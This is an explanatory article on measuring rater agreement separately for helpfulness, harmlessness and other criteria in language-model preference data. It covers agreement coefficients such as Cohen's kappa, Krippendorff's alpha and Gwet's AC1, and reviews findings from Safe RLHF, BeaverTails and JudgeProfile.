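# Measuring rater agreement separately on helpfulness, harmlessness and other preference criteria

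## What does it mean to measure agreement one criterion at a time?

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on preference data, which records which of two responses to the same prompt a *rater* judged better. A rater may be a person or another language model. Raters often disagree, so developers measure how much they agree before deciding how much to rely on their judgments. The result depends in part on the question raters are asked. Developers can ask which response is better overall, or they can ask about one *criterion* at a time, meaning a single quality such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and calculate how often raters gave the same answer on each.

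Papers in this field use various terms for a criterion, such as dimension, attribute, objective and value. *Panacea* (2024), which presents a method for training one model to serve many different trade-offs, offers a definition that fits most of these terms: a "single, self-consistent, and independent aspect of evaluating LLM [large language model] responses". Independence is the demanding part, because a rater who judges harmlessness has to answer as if helpfulness did not matter.

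### How a preference pair trains a model

To produce a preference pair, a model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and a rater compares them two at a time. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) gathered three to six distinct responses for each prompt. Since k responses make k(k − 1)/2 pairs, each prompt yielded 3 to 15 comparisons. Each pair is recorded as the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l, where w and l stand for "win" and "lose". Early work relied on human raters. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers make such data, describes a shift toward model raters to cut cost and variability. Model raters have their own biases, such as favouring longer responses.

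One way to train on these pairs goes through a *reward model*, a separate model that gives any response a numerical score R. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(y_w beats y_l, given x) = σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to push the language model toward responses that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from a reference version of the model.

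*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. For each response, it divides the probability that the model in training assigns to that response by the probability that a frozen reference model assigns to it. The logarithm of this ratio, multiplied by a constant, replaces the score R. Training then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both methods use only which response the rater preferred, without the rater's reasons.

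### What an overall label leaves out

An *overall label* is a rater's single judgment of which response is better, taking all the criteria together. The rater decides how helpful and how harmful each response is and how to weigh the two against each other, but reports only the result. Developers choose whether to collect labels this way. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choice of criteria among designers' decisions, along with whether to preserve disagreement or average it out, and notes that technical reports often give only partial reasons for such choices, or none.

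Suppose two raters read the same pair of responses, and both judge response B to be 2 points better than response A on helpfulness and 3 points worse on harmlessness. One rater weights the criteria equally, gets a net score for B of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, and picks A. The other puts 70% of the weight on helpfulness, gets 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5, and picks B. These raters differ only in their priorities, but someone who sees only the labels can't tell that, because the labels would look the same if the raters shared their priorities and one of them had skimmed response B.

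Unanimous overall labels can be misleading too. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of about 166,800 preference comparisons, includes both overall labels and separate labels for the same pairs. In the paper's example, a user asks for the most effective poisons, and response A starts to comply while response B declines. The separate labels mark A as more helpful and B as safer, but the overall label shows only that B was preferred. A model trained on the overall label therefore gets no information that A was better on any criterion.

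In medicine, raters' overall preferences seem to differ fairly often from their own scores on individual criteria. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares clinicians' overall votes between two answers with their scores for those answers on separate safety criteria. Depending on the criterion, the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one in 39.0% to 46.0% of votes. "No higher" includes ties, so these figures do not mean that clinicians picked the more dangerous answer nearly half the time. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer scored no higher on any safety criterion. Something other than the measured safety criteria decided those votes, and it cannot be identified from the votes alone.

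A developer can tell raters how much weight to give each criterion instead of letting them decide. For *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, compared answers on helpfulness and verbosity (here meaning an appropriate length). The instructions gave each criterion the same weight, 0.7071, and warned that the two might conflict. In principle, this removes one source of disagreement. But each worker still had to combine two impressions into one choice, and the researchers received only that choice, recorded as a single letter.

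All of this assumes that raters can settle on weights, which Flanigan and Si (2026) doubt in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They use "internal pluralism" to describe a person who judges by several priorities, each with its own authority. In their example, someone who must decide whether a runaway trolley spares a thousand people or their own mother may have no settled answer. At best, a forced choice fails to record the conflict, and at worst it prompts an arbitrary answer.

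Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of their own, one that assumes this difficulty away by reducing all the evidence to one score difference and treating hesitation as noise. If raters split evenly on a pair, the best-fitting gap between the scores is zero, the same as for two responses so alike that nobody minds which one wins. Flanigan and Si work with a formal model and simulations, and they consider simpler decisions than choosing between chatbot replies. But they argue that the point applies wherever pairwise comparisons serve as evidence of what people value, and the single-pair case doesn't depend on the kind of decision.

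### A pair with no single winner

Raters can instead judge each criterion separately. In Dai and colleagues' study, raters first marked each response as safe or unsafe, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses independently on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Early talks with the annotation team had shown that workers could struggle to separate the criteria, so the researchers wrote guides to explain the difference. After this preparation, raters agreed with one another more often on the separate questions than a comparison group did on a single overall question.

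Dai and colleagues' main example is a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks. Response B does what the user asked and is more complete and better structured. They expect raters to prefer B on helpfulness and A on harmlessness, and to mark A as harmless and B as harmful.

If three careful raters all answer that way, they agree fully on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The pair still has no winner until somebody picks a rule for combining the two answers. Hiring more raters or writing clearer instructions wouldn't change this, because nobody has made a mistake. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) includes one such rule, called "safe-first", as a baseline. If both responses are harmless, the more helpful one wins; if only one is harmless, that one wins. Safe-first picks A in the serial-killer pair,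 while a rule that put helpfulness first would pick B from the same votes.

The example shows the difference between two quantities that are easy to confuse. *Within-criterion agreement* is how far raters agree on a single criterion. *Cross-criterion consistency* is whether the criteria favour the same response in a pair. A pair can have one without the other. In a *disputed pair*, raters disagree on the same criterion. In a *conflicting pair*, different criteria favour different responses. The table shows the four combinations, with invented votes from three raters.

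| Votes on helpfulness | Votes on harmlessness | Disputed? | Conflicting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | A, A, A | No | No |
| A, A, B | A, A, B | Yes | No |
| B, B, B | A, A, A (the serial-killer request) | No | Yes |
| B, B, A | A, A, B | Yes | Yes, by majority |

A developer who throws out every pair with a split vote keeps the serial-killer pair, while one who throws out every pair with conflicting criteria keeps the pair that A won 2–1 on both criteria. The majority vote determines which response a criterion favours, and a single rater can reverse a 2–1 result. In the bottom row, one changed vote on either criterion would end the conflict, whereas in the serial-killer pair two raters would have to change their votes on the same criterion.

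Anyone who compares labels across criteria also needs to check what "winner" means in each dataset. *Safe RLHF* labels the more helpful response the winner in its helpfulness data, but the more *harmful* response the winner in its harmlessness data, because that data trains a "cost model" whose score rises with harm. In the serial-killer pair, response B is the winner in both sets, so comparing winners directly would wrongly count the pair as one on which the criteria agree.

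### Two uses of the word "consensus"

Published papers use "consensus" for both quantities. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on evaluating automatic grammar correction, uses the word for separate judgments that coincide. The researchers kept pairs on which all three language-model judgments agreed and discarded pairs on which they split 2–1.

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses three model raters, in a method called "multi-evaluator consensus gating". But one rater scores helpfulness, another factuality and another conciseness. The method keeps a response only when the three scores are close together and either all high or all low. A fourth model looks for flaws, but it subtracts the same small penalty from every score, so it isn't a second rater on any criterion. The filter therefore measures whether scores on different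 criteria agree, and it does so for single responses rather than pairs. It cannot detect a disputed judgment of helpfulness, because only one rater judges helpfulness.

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each criterion, such as harmlessness or humour, as a player in a cooperative game. Its "consensus" refers to how the players' gains and losses balance while the model trains. Reward models supply the scores, and the method does not check whether different raters would judge the same response alike.

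Other papers use more exact terms for agreement among criteria. *VC-Soup* (2026) gives each pair a "value consistency" score, which approaches 1 when all the criteria favour the chosen response to a similar degree. *STAGE* (2026) describes reward consistency sampling, a filter that keeps a pair only if the preferred response scores at least as high as the other on every criterion. If a paper uses "consensus" without explaining it, a reader can check how many raters judged the same criterion on the same pair. If only one rater did, the paper has no measure of agreement within a criterion, however many raters it employed in total.

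## How is agreement on a single criterion calculated?

To measure agreement on one criterion, a developer needs at least two ratings of the same item on that criterion. The item may be a pair ("which response is more helpful?") or a single response ("is this response unsafe?"). The simplest measure is *percent agreement* (P_o), the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer.

Percent agreement is hard to interpret alone, because raters sometimes agree by luck. Two raters who tossed coins to choose between responses would agree on about half the pairs. Two raters who each marked 95% of responses safe without reading them would agree on about 90%. Most agreement coefficients therefore compare P_o with an expected level of agreement, P_e:

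coefficient = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A value of 1 means raters always agreed, 0 means they agreed only as often as expected, and a negative value means they agreed less often than expected. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate P_e, which nobody can observe directly. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), a paper on measuring rater reliability, warns that the word "chance" can obscure the fact that P_e follows from a model of how raters would answer if they had no real basis for agreeing.

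### Two raters and two answers

Cohen's kappa (κ), which dates from 1960, uses each rater's own answer rates. If two raters choose between responses A and B, then

P_e = (rater 1's rate of A × rater 2's rate of A) + (rater 1's rate of B × rater 2's rate of B)

Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs on helpfulness. Both choose A on 40 pairs, both choose B on 40, and they disagree on the other 20, with each rater choosing A on 10 of them. Each rater therefore chose A half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is P_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Observed agreement is 0.80, so κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

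### More raters, missing ratings and ordered scores

Fleiss' kappa covers designs with three or more raters per item. If n raters judge item i, and n_ij of them give answer j, agreement on that item is

P_i = Σ_j n_ij(n_ij − 1) / (n(n − 1))

P_i is the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer on item i. Three raters form three pairs, so a 3–0 vote scores 1 and a 2–1 vote scores 1/3. P_o is the average of P_i over all items, and P_e = Σ_j p_j², where p_j is answer j's share of all the ratings. Every item needs the same number of ratings, but different people can rate different items.

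In crowdsourced data, each person may rate only a few items, and some items end up with more ratings than others. Krippendorff's alpha (α) can handle these gaps. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the dataset. When the rating options have no order, the difference is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they don't. The calculation works with missing ratings but leaves out items that only one person rated.

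Fleiss' kappa and alpha estimate chance agreement from all raters' answers pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own rates. Suppose one rater prefers A in 70 of 100 pairs, and another prefers A in only 30 pairs, all among those 70. They agree on 60 pairs. Cohen's P_e is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, which gives κ = 0.31. When the ratings are pooled, half of them are A, so P_e is 0.50 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.20. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement measures, describes alpha for two raters as equivalent to Cohen's kappa. That is nearly true when the two raters prefer A in the same number of pairs, but in this example alpha is also 0.20.

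Many datasets use scores instead of choices, and a rater who gives a 3 where another gives a 4 has not disagreed as badly as one who gives a 0. *Quadratic weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. Two scores s_k and s_l receive the weight

w_kl = 1 − ((s_k − s_l) / (s_max − s_min))²

On a scale from 0 to 4, two ratings one point apart get 0.94 of full credit, two points apart get 0.75, and four points apart get none. P_o and P_e become averages of these weights, and the rest of the formula stays the same. The developers of HelpSteer2, a public dataset of scored responses, chose this version. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored how easy it was to access models for satellite and map data. Whenever they disagreed, their scores were one level apart, and weighted kappa was 0.912, higher than the unweighted figure.

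If raters may call two responses equal, the developer has to decide how to treat ties before calculating agreement. One option is to count "tie" as a third answer, so that one rater choosing A and another choosing a tie is as serious a disagreement as A against B. Another is to place the tie midway between A and B and use quadratic weights, which gives A against a tie 0.75 of the credit for full agreement. A third is to drop every pair of responses that any rater called a tie, but this usually raises agreement because it removes the closest pairs.

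### Why a rare answer lowers kappa

Suppose the two raters from the helpfulness example read one response from each of the 100 pairs and decide whether it is unsafe. Both say "safe" 91 times, both say "unsafe" once, and they disagree 8 times, with each rater alone in saying "unsafe" four times. They agree on 92% of responses, compared with 80% of pairs on helpfulness. But each rater says "safe" 95 times, so P_e = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16.

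Part of that drop reflects a real problem, because the two raters each flagged five responses and agreed on only one. A developer who wanted to remove unsafe responses would get a very different set from each rater.

Kappa can fall even when raters are just as accurate. If two raters each give the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of each other and of the true answer, they agree on 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²). If the true answers split evenly, kappa is 0.64. If only 5% of responses are truly unsafe, agreement is still 82%, but each rater says "safe" 86% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance (P_e) rises to 0.76 and kappa falls to 0.25. Without knowing how often raters gave each answer, a reader can't tell from a kappa of 0.64 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness which criterion they judged more accurately.

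*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether chatbots know when a user's remembered preference should guide an answer, provides a more extreme example than either of these. Two raters checked whether the user's request in each of 400 situations sounded natural and could be answered. One rater rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with no overlap. They therefore agreed on 97.75% of situations, but raters answering at random at the same rates would be expected to agree on 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. The same two raters agreed less often on which candidate replies were acceptable (87.72%), but kappa for that question was 0.728.

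If one rater never uses the rare answer, kappa is 0 because P_e equals P_o. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, has several subsets like this. If neither rater uses the rare answer, the formula becomes 0/0. Lu and colleagues report a dash instead of a kappa for one such question, on which their raters agreed 400 times out of 400. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* gives 0.00 for an attribute on which raters agreed on 14 models out of 14. The 0.00 must be a convention, since perfect agreement makes kappa either 1 or undefined.

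The same thing happens with model raters. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models yes-or-no questions about chatbot responses, including whether each one was helpful. On English requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, the models agreed about helpfulness 90.14% of the time, with an alpha of 0.19. On requests involving violence, crime and similar harms, they agreed 90.19% of the time, with an alpha of 0.78. If these percentages are averages over pairs of models, the formula for alpha implies that the less common answer made up about one in 15 ratings on the advice and decision requests and about one in three on the harmful ones.

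Ordered scores have a similar problem when they bunch together, and weights don't solve it. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two raters scoring the form of legal summaries gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but quadratic weighted kappa was −0.11. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset*, Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2026) had two raters score the coherence of written justifications from 0 to 10. The raters were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but alpha was −0.043. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of scores more than to serious disagreement. That seems right, but the scores would still give almost no help in choosing the better text in a preference pair, because an alpha near zero means that two scores for the same text differ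 about as much as scores for different texts.

Gwet's AC1 is a common alternative for skewed answers. It has the same overall form but a different baseline:

P_e = Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j) / (q − 1), where q is the number of possible answers

When raters choose between two answers, AC1's P_e falls toward 0 as one answer becomes rare, while kappa's P_e rises toward 1. In the unsafe-response example, P_e is 0.095 for AC1 and 0.905 for kappa, and AC1 is 0.91. AC2 adds weights for ordered scores.

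Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) report both coefficients for the same answers in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. They paid 46 people to grade documents returned by search systems. One yes-or-no question was whether a document fully resolved the user's need, and only 11.8% of the answers were yes. Fleiss' kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. Both coefficients imply the same raw agreement, about 88%, so the whole gap comes from their different baselines for chance agreement.

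The higher coefficient is not necessarily the better one to report. *Multi-Label Agreement* describes a dispute over AC1. Konstantinidis and colleagues recommend it for small samples with skewed answers, because their simulations show that it often varies less from sample to sample. Vach and Gerke object that it estimates something different from kappa and cannot simply replace it. PairPref supports the objection, since AC1 would be about 0.98 on the question about natural requests, although the two raters never rejected the same request. AC1 is a reasonable summary of how often raters agree overall, but it is little help in judging whether they can find the same rare cases. For a yes-or-no criterion, the four counts (both yes, both no, and each kind of disagreement) are more useful than any coefficient, and a reader can calculate all the coefficients from them.

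The table matches each measure to a design, partly following James.

| Measure | Raters per item | Handles missing ratings? | Handles ordered scores? | Source of P_e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or an average over rater pairs | Yes, using items that both rated | No | None |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | No | Each rater's own answer rates |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Two | No | Yes | Each rater's own answer rates |
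| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more, the same number for every item | No | No | Pooled answer rates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes | Pooled answer rates |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Yes | Only as AC2 | Pooled answer rates, with a baseline that falls as answers become skewed |

### One rater or a panel

These coefficients all describe how well one rater's answers match another's. Developers often train on an average or a majority vote, which is more stable than any single rating. For numerical scores, the *intraclass correlation* (ICC) can describe either single ratings or averages. The single-rater version is the expected correlation between two people's scores for the same items, and the panel version is the expected correlation between two separate panels' average scores.

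Schmidt and colleagues report both for grades from 0 to 4. Alpha for one rater is 0.571, and the single-rater ICC is almost identical at 0.572. For the average of a panel, usually of three people, the ICC is 0.802. The Spearman–Brown formula links the two levels. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.572 and k = 3, this gives 0.80. A criterion with a single-rater value of only 0.30 would need ten raters to reach 0.81.

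The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent and so partly cancel out. If every rater on the panel favours longer responses, averaging won't remove that bias, and the panel's reliability will still look high. Panel and single-rater figures are also not directly comparable, since a panel figure of 0.80 on helpfulness and a single-rater figure of 0.57 on harmlessness could come from equally consistent raters.

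### What one number leaves uncertain

A coefficient describes a whole dataset and doesn't identify the doubtful pairs. The helpfulness example had 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.60. Raters could get that result by making occasional slips on any pair. They could also get it if 60 pairs were obvious and they guessed on the other 40, since they would agree on the 60 and, by chance, on about 20 of the rest. In that case, about a quarter of the pairs they agreed on would be as doubtful as the pairs they disagreed on.

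To assess a single pair, a developer needs several votes on it, which can be combined into a score such as *vote share* (votes for A minus votes for B, divided by the number of raters). With only three votes, chance can still affect the result a lot. If 70% of all possible raters would prefer A, a random panel of three would pick B by majority 22% of the time. If raters were evenly divided, a panel of three would still be unanimous a quarter of the time.

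Kappa is also uncertain. Its approximate standard error on N items is √(P_o(1 − P_o) / N) / (1 − P_e). For the 100 helpfulness pairs this is 0.08, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.76. The estimate is much less stable when one answer is rare. On the unsafe question, kappa would have risen from 0.16 to 0.33 if one rater had flagged one more of the responses the other flagged, and fallen to −0.05 if one rater had missed the only response they both flagged. On helpfulness, one changed answer moves kappa by only 0.02.

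Researchers often estimate the interval by *bootstrapping*: drawing many random samples from the rated items, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the coefficient each time. Related items must be sampled together because they are not independent. Lu and colleagues resampled whole pairs of situations 5,000 times because both situations in a pair were built around the same request. Their kappa for whether a preference applied was 0.985, with an interval from 0.965 to 1.000.

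That interval shows how much agreement might vary with other items, but not with other raters. Two people who happen to read the instructions the same way can produce a high kappa and a narrow interval, even if a third person would agree with neither. Schmidt and colleagues had enough raters to run a partial check, which a study with two raters can't do. When they left out each of the 46 raters in turn, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581.

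### Where 0.6 and 0.8 come from

Papers often call agreement acceptable above 0.6 and strong above 0.8. Both numbers appear in a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which labels kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing a clinical example. For alpha, Krippendorff advises relying on data at 0.8 or above and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. He also argued that the standard should depend on how serious the consequences of being wrong are. Neither source based its thresholds on the results of training a model on the ratings.

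Authors don't apply the labels consistently either. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* calls a kappa of 0.696 "moderate", although it is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. In *PIVOTS-Bench*, a benchmark about relationships between people in videos, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) take an alpha of 0.8125 as a sign that their ratings are reliable. Their raters started from scores that GPT-5 had proposed and changed about a quarter of them. A shared starting point can raise agreement by itself, and comparing alpha with a cut-off would not reveal this effect.

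A fixed cut-off also requires raters to agree more often on some criteria than on others. The table shows how often two raters with the same answer rates would have to agree to reach each value of Cohen's kappa.

| How often each rater gives the rarer answer | Agreement needed for κ = 0.6 | Agreement needed for κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 93.6% |
| 5% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
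| 1% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

If a developer required 0.6 on every criterion, raters could disagree about helpfulness on one pair in five, but about a rare safety problem on fewer than one response in 25. The developer may want a stricter standard for safety, since missing a safety problem can do more harm than misjudging helpfulness. But then the reason for the stricter standard is the harm an error does, as Krippendorff suggested, and the developer could set the standard directly. James describes another option from Wong and colleagues, who would replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks based on replication. They would repeat the rating task and see how closely the new results match the old ones.

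## Do raters agree more when each criterion is asked about separately?

Asking about each criterion separately can raise agreement when raters see the same differences between two responses but weigh the criteria differently. In the earlier example, two raters both found response B more helpful and less harmless than response A, but the one who weighted the criteria equally picked A and the one who put 70% of the weight on helpfulness picked B. A third rater who scored the responses the same way but put only 40% of the weight on helpfulness would pick A, so the overall labels would split 2–1. With separate questions, all three would agree that B is more helpful and A is more harmless.

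This advantage depends on the pair. If one response is better on both criteria, the weights don't matter, and raters who notice this will agree whichever question they answer. If two responses are equally harmless, as two soup recipes usually are, raters who must name the more harmless one can only guess, and any two of them will agree about half the time. Their overall labels would depend on helpfulness and might match far more often. Separate questions could therefore raise or lower measured agreement, depending on the mix of pairs in the dataset.

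### The first comparisons, in 2023

Dai and colleagues compared separate questions about helpfulness and safety with a single question about overall preference while building *Safe RLHF*. When raters ranked responses on each criterion separately, they agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The researchers also asked for overall preferences on responses from the first round of the study, and raters agreed on those 61.65% of the time.

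All three figures are raw percentages. If chance agreement is 50%, the corrected values are roughly 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. Agreement is still higher on the separate questions, but all three values are low.

Dai and colleagues also checked raters' work against their own judgments, sampling at least 10% of every batch. Average approval was at least 90% with separate questions but below 80% with the overall question. However, batches needed 90% approval to be accepted, so the higher figure may cover only accepted batches.

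Neither result isolates the effect of separating the questions. Dai and colleagues do not say they assigned raters to the two versions at random, and they give no margin of error. They kept the 70 of about 200 candidates who matched the researchers' answer keys at least 90% of the time, then trained them with written guides to tell helpfulness from harmlessness. Instructions on how to weigh the two criteria might also have raised agreement on the overall question.

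Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that agreement rose by about 15% after they changed the rating procedure for *BeaverTails*, a dataset from the same research group. But raters ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately both before and after the change. For the first two weeks, they judged whether each response was safe and gave both rankings in a single stage. The researchers then split the work into two stages. In the first, raters judged safety across 14 categories of harm. In the second, they saw each response with its safety label and gave the two rankings.

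The 15% increase was in agreement between raters and researchers during quality checks, not among raters, and it could be relative or in percentage points. The raters had also had more practice by then. The result supports breaking up a vague criterion more than it supports separating harmlessness from helpfulness.

Much of the original disagreement was about harmlessness. Raters and researchers differed over whether an incorrect answer counts as harmful and how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control. Asking about helpfulness separately could not settle either issue, but the project's written guide settled parts of both. Under the guide, a factual error makes a response unsafe only if it concerns law, morality or personal safety, so a false account of what happened on 6 January 2021 counts as safe. Raters following the guide ignore law and morality when judging helpfulness,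 so they rank a more detailed plan for a crime higher.

Rules like these make answers more uniform, but two raters who both rank the crime plan first may have followed the same instruction rather than independently reached the same judgment. The guide also required raters to rank every safe response above every unsafe one on harmlessness, so raters who agreed on which response in a pair was safe and which was unsafe had to rank the pair in the same order.

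In the full BeaverTails dataset, raters agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a response was safe, 62.39% on which response was more helpful and 60.91% on which was more harmless. The two ranking figures are close to the 61.65% that Dai and colleagues found for an overall question. The datasets contain different responses, so this comparison doesn't directly test whether asking separate questions raises agreement. But agreement on the separate questions differed between the two projects by about six percentage points, roughly the size of the gain in agreement in *Safe RLHF*. A gain that small could come from differences in the responses or the raters.

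Separate questions also give raters two chances to disagree about each pair. If disagreements on the two criteria were independent, the *Safe RLHF* rates would imply that two raters agreed on both for about 46% of pairs (0.69 × 0.6653). Raters who guessed would agree on both criteria 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a single question, so the 46% isn't directly comparable with single-question agreement as a sign of quality. Still, a developer who dropped every pair with a split on either criterion would lose more data than one who dropped splits on the overall label.

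*PKU-SafeRLHF* has both overall and separate labels for the same pairs, which a better comparison would need. If several raters independently gave both kinds of label, a researcher could compare agreement on the same responses. Ji and colleagues say that their labels are more consistent than those in BeaverTails, but they credit this to having people and AI annotate together. Separating the criteria can't explain the improvement, since BeaverTails also separated them.

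### A larger test with model raters

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale, with language models as raters. They had 21 models choose an overall winner in each of 50,013 response pairs from 17 public sources. The models also compared the responses on 87 attributes, including clarity, verbosity and harmfulness. For each attribute, they chose which response had *more* of it, not which was better. A model might therefore agree that a response is wordier without treating this as a fault.

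The models answered every attribute question twice, with the order of the responses reversed the second time, giving 182.7 million answers in total. The two smallest models picked whichever response came second about 80% of the time. Cao and colleagues left them out of the main analysis, which leaves 19 models and 171 pairs.

When two models chose the same overall winner, they agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons that counted. When they chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9%, which Cao and colleagues call "hidden consensus". In one case, the 19 models split 8 to 11 over two responses about home workouts. All 19 rated response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer about insight rated response A more insightful. This resembles the example of the three raters, with specificity and insight in place of helpfulness and harmlessness.

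### How much of the gain comes from selection

An attribute comparison counted toward those percentages only if both models kept their answers when the order changed. The models chose an overall winner only once, so those choices were not checked for consistency. Cao and colleagues also calculated agreement from the first reading alone, and for a "core" set of 20 attributes. Core attributes had to score at or above the median both for how often models gave a clear answer and for how often that answer stayed the same when the order changed. The table shows the results for the 19 models.

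| Attribute comparisons included | Agreement on overall winner | Agreement on attributes | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 87 attributes, first reading | 76.7% | 76.5% | −0.2 |
| Core 20 attributes, first reading | 76.7% | 81.0% | +4.3 |
| All 87 attributes, stable answers only | 77.1% | 90.7% | +13.6 |
| Core 20 attributes, stable answers only | 77.1% | 93.7% | +16.6 |

Asking separate questions did not increase agreement when neither the attributes nor the answers were selected. Choosing the core attributes raised attribute agreement by 4.5 points, and keeping only stable answers raised it by 14.2. Together they raised it by 17.2 points, which accounts for the entire 16.6-point gap between 93.7% and 77.1%.

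A stability filter would raise agreement on almost any question. Suppose all models share the same underlying answer, but each has an independent 13.6% chance of error every time it answers. Two models answering once would agree 76.5% of the time. If each answered twice and we kept only the cases where both models repeated their own answers, they would agree on 95.3% of those cases. This overstates the effect, because real disagreements are not all random errors. But agreement on overall choices started at almost the same level, 76.7%, and might also have risen a lot if the models had made those choices twice and the same filter had been applied.

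The filter also keeps only the roughly 30% of possible attribute comparisons for which both models gave a stable answer. When Cao and colleagues counted "no clear direction" as an answer, average kappa was 0.491 for overall choices and 0.425 for stable attributes. By this measure, models agreed less about attributes than about overall choices, because they often disagreed about whether the responses differed on an attribute at all.

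Cao and colleagues report these checks themselves and limit their main claim to comparisons that both models can judge reliably. Their result is still useful to a developer who can ask every question twice and leave many answers blank, but it isn't evidence that separating the criteria will increase agreement for a developer who asks each question once and uses every answer.

### Different weights or different readings

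Cao and colleagues picked out cases in which two models had stable answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one. The models still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, which selection doesn't explain. One possible reason is that the models weight the attributes differently. Some of these splits could also come from attributes without a stable answer, or from mistakes in the single overall choice.

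Other evidence supports the explanation based on weights. Cao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts each model's overall choices from its attribute answers, with one weight per attribute. When they split the data in half, each model's weights were similar in both halves, with an estimated reliability of 0.911 to 0.986. The average correlation between different models' weights was only 0.609. These differences remained when the researchers replaced each model's attribute answers with the majority answer of all 19 models, so differences in the attribute answers cannot fully explain them.

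But models also disagreed about attributes that matter a lot to the overall choice. In an analysis of all 21 models, those that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0% of the time, even after the stability filter. Both attributes were in the top quarter by weight. An average over 87 attributes can hide these disagreements, because models easily agree on attributes such as verbosity. Two models that agree about length, tone and formatting may still choose different winners because only one rates the answer as correct.

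Cao and colleagues also replaced either a model's attribute answers or its weights with another model's. With the model's own answers and weights, the formula predicted 82.2% of its overall choices. This fell to 73.9% with substitute answers and to 79.9% with substitute weights. The researchers caution that the two replacements differ in size and do not measure which cause matters more. Still, the result does not support the idea that models mostly give the same attribute answers and differ only in how they weight them.

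### What the human checks add

Cao and colleagues ran a small study with seven people and 23 response pairs. Raters agreed 62.1% of the time on the overall choice and 92.3% of the time on attributes. Low agreement on the overall choice was likely because the researchers had picked 21 of the pairs for having winners that models disagreed about. They also asked about only two or three attributes per pair. On the two control pairs, the result was reversed, with 100% agreement on the winner and 84.7% on attributes. Two pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but the reversal fits a case where one response is clearly better and how raters weight the attributes makes little difference.

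The raters always chose a winner before they compared attributes, so the first answer may have influenced the later ones. A stronger test would randomly assign people to answer either separate questions or an overall question, and would use an ordinary sample of pairs. Both groups would need equally careful instructions, the same option to call a tie, and the same number of times to answer each question.

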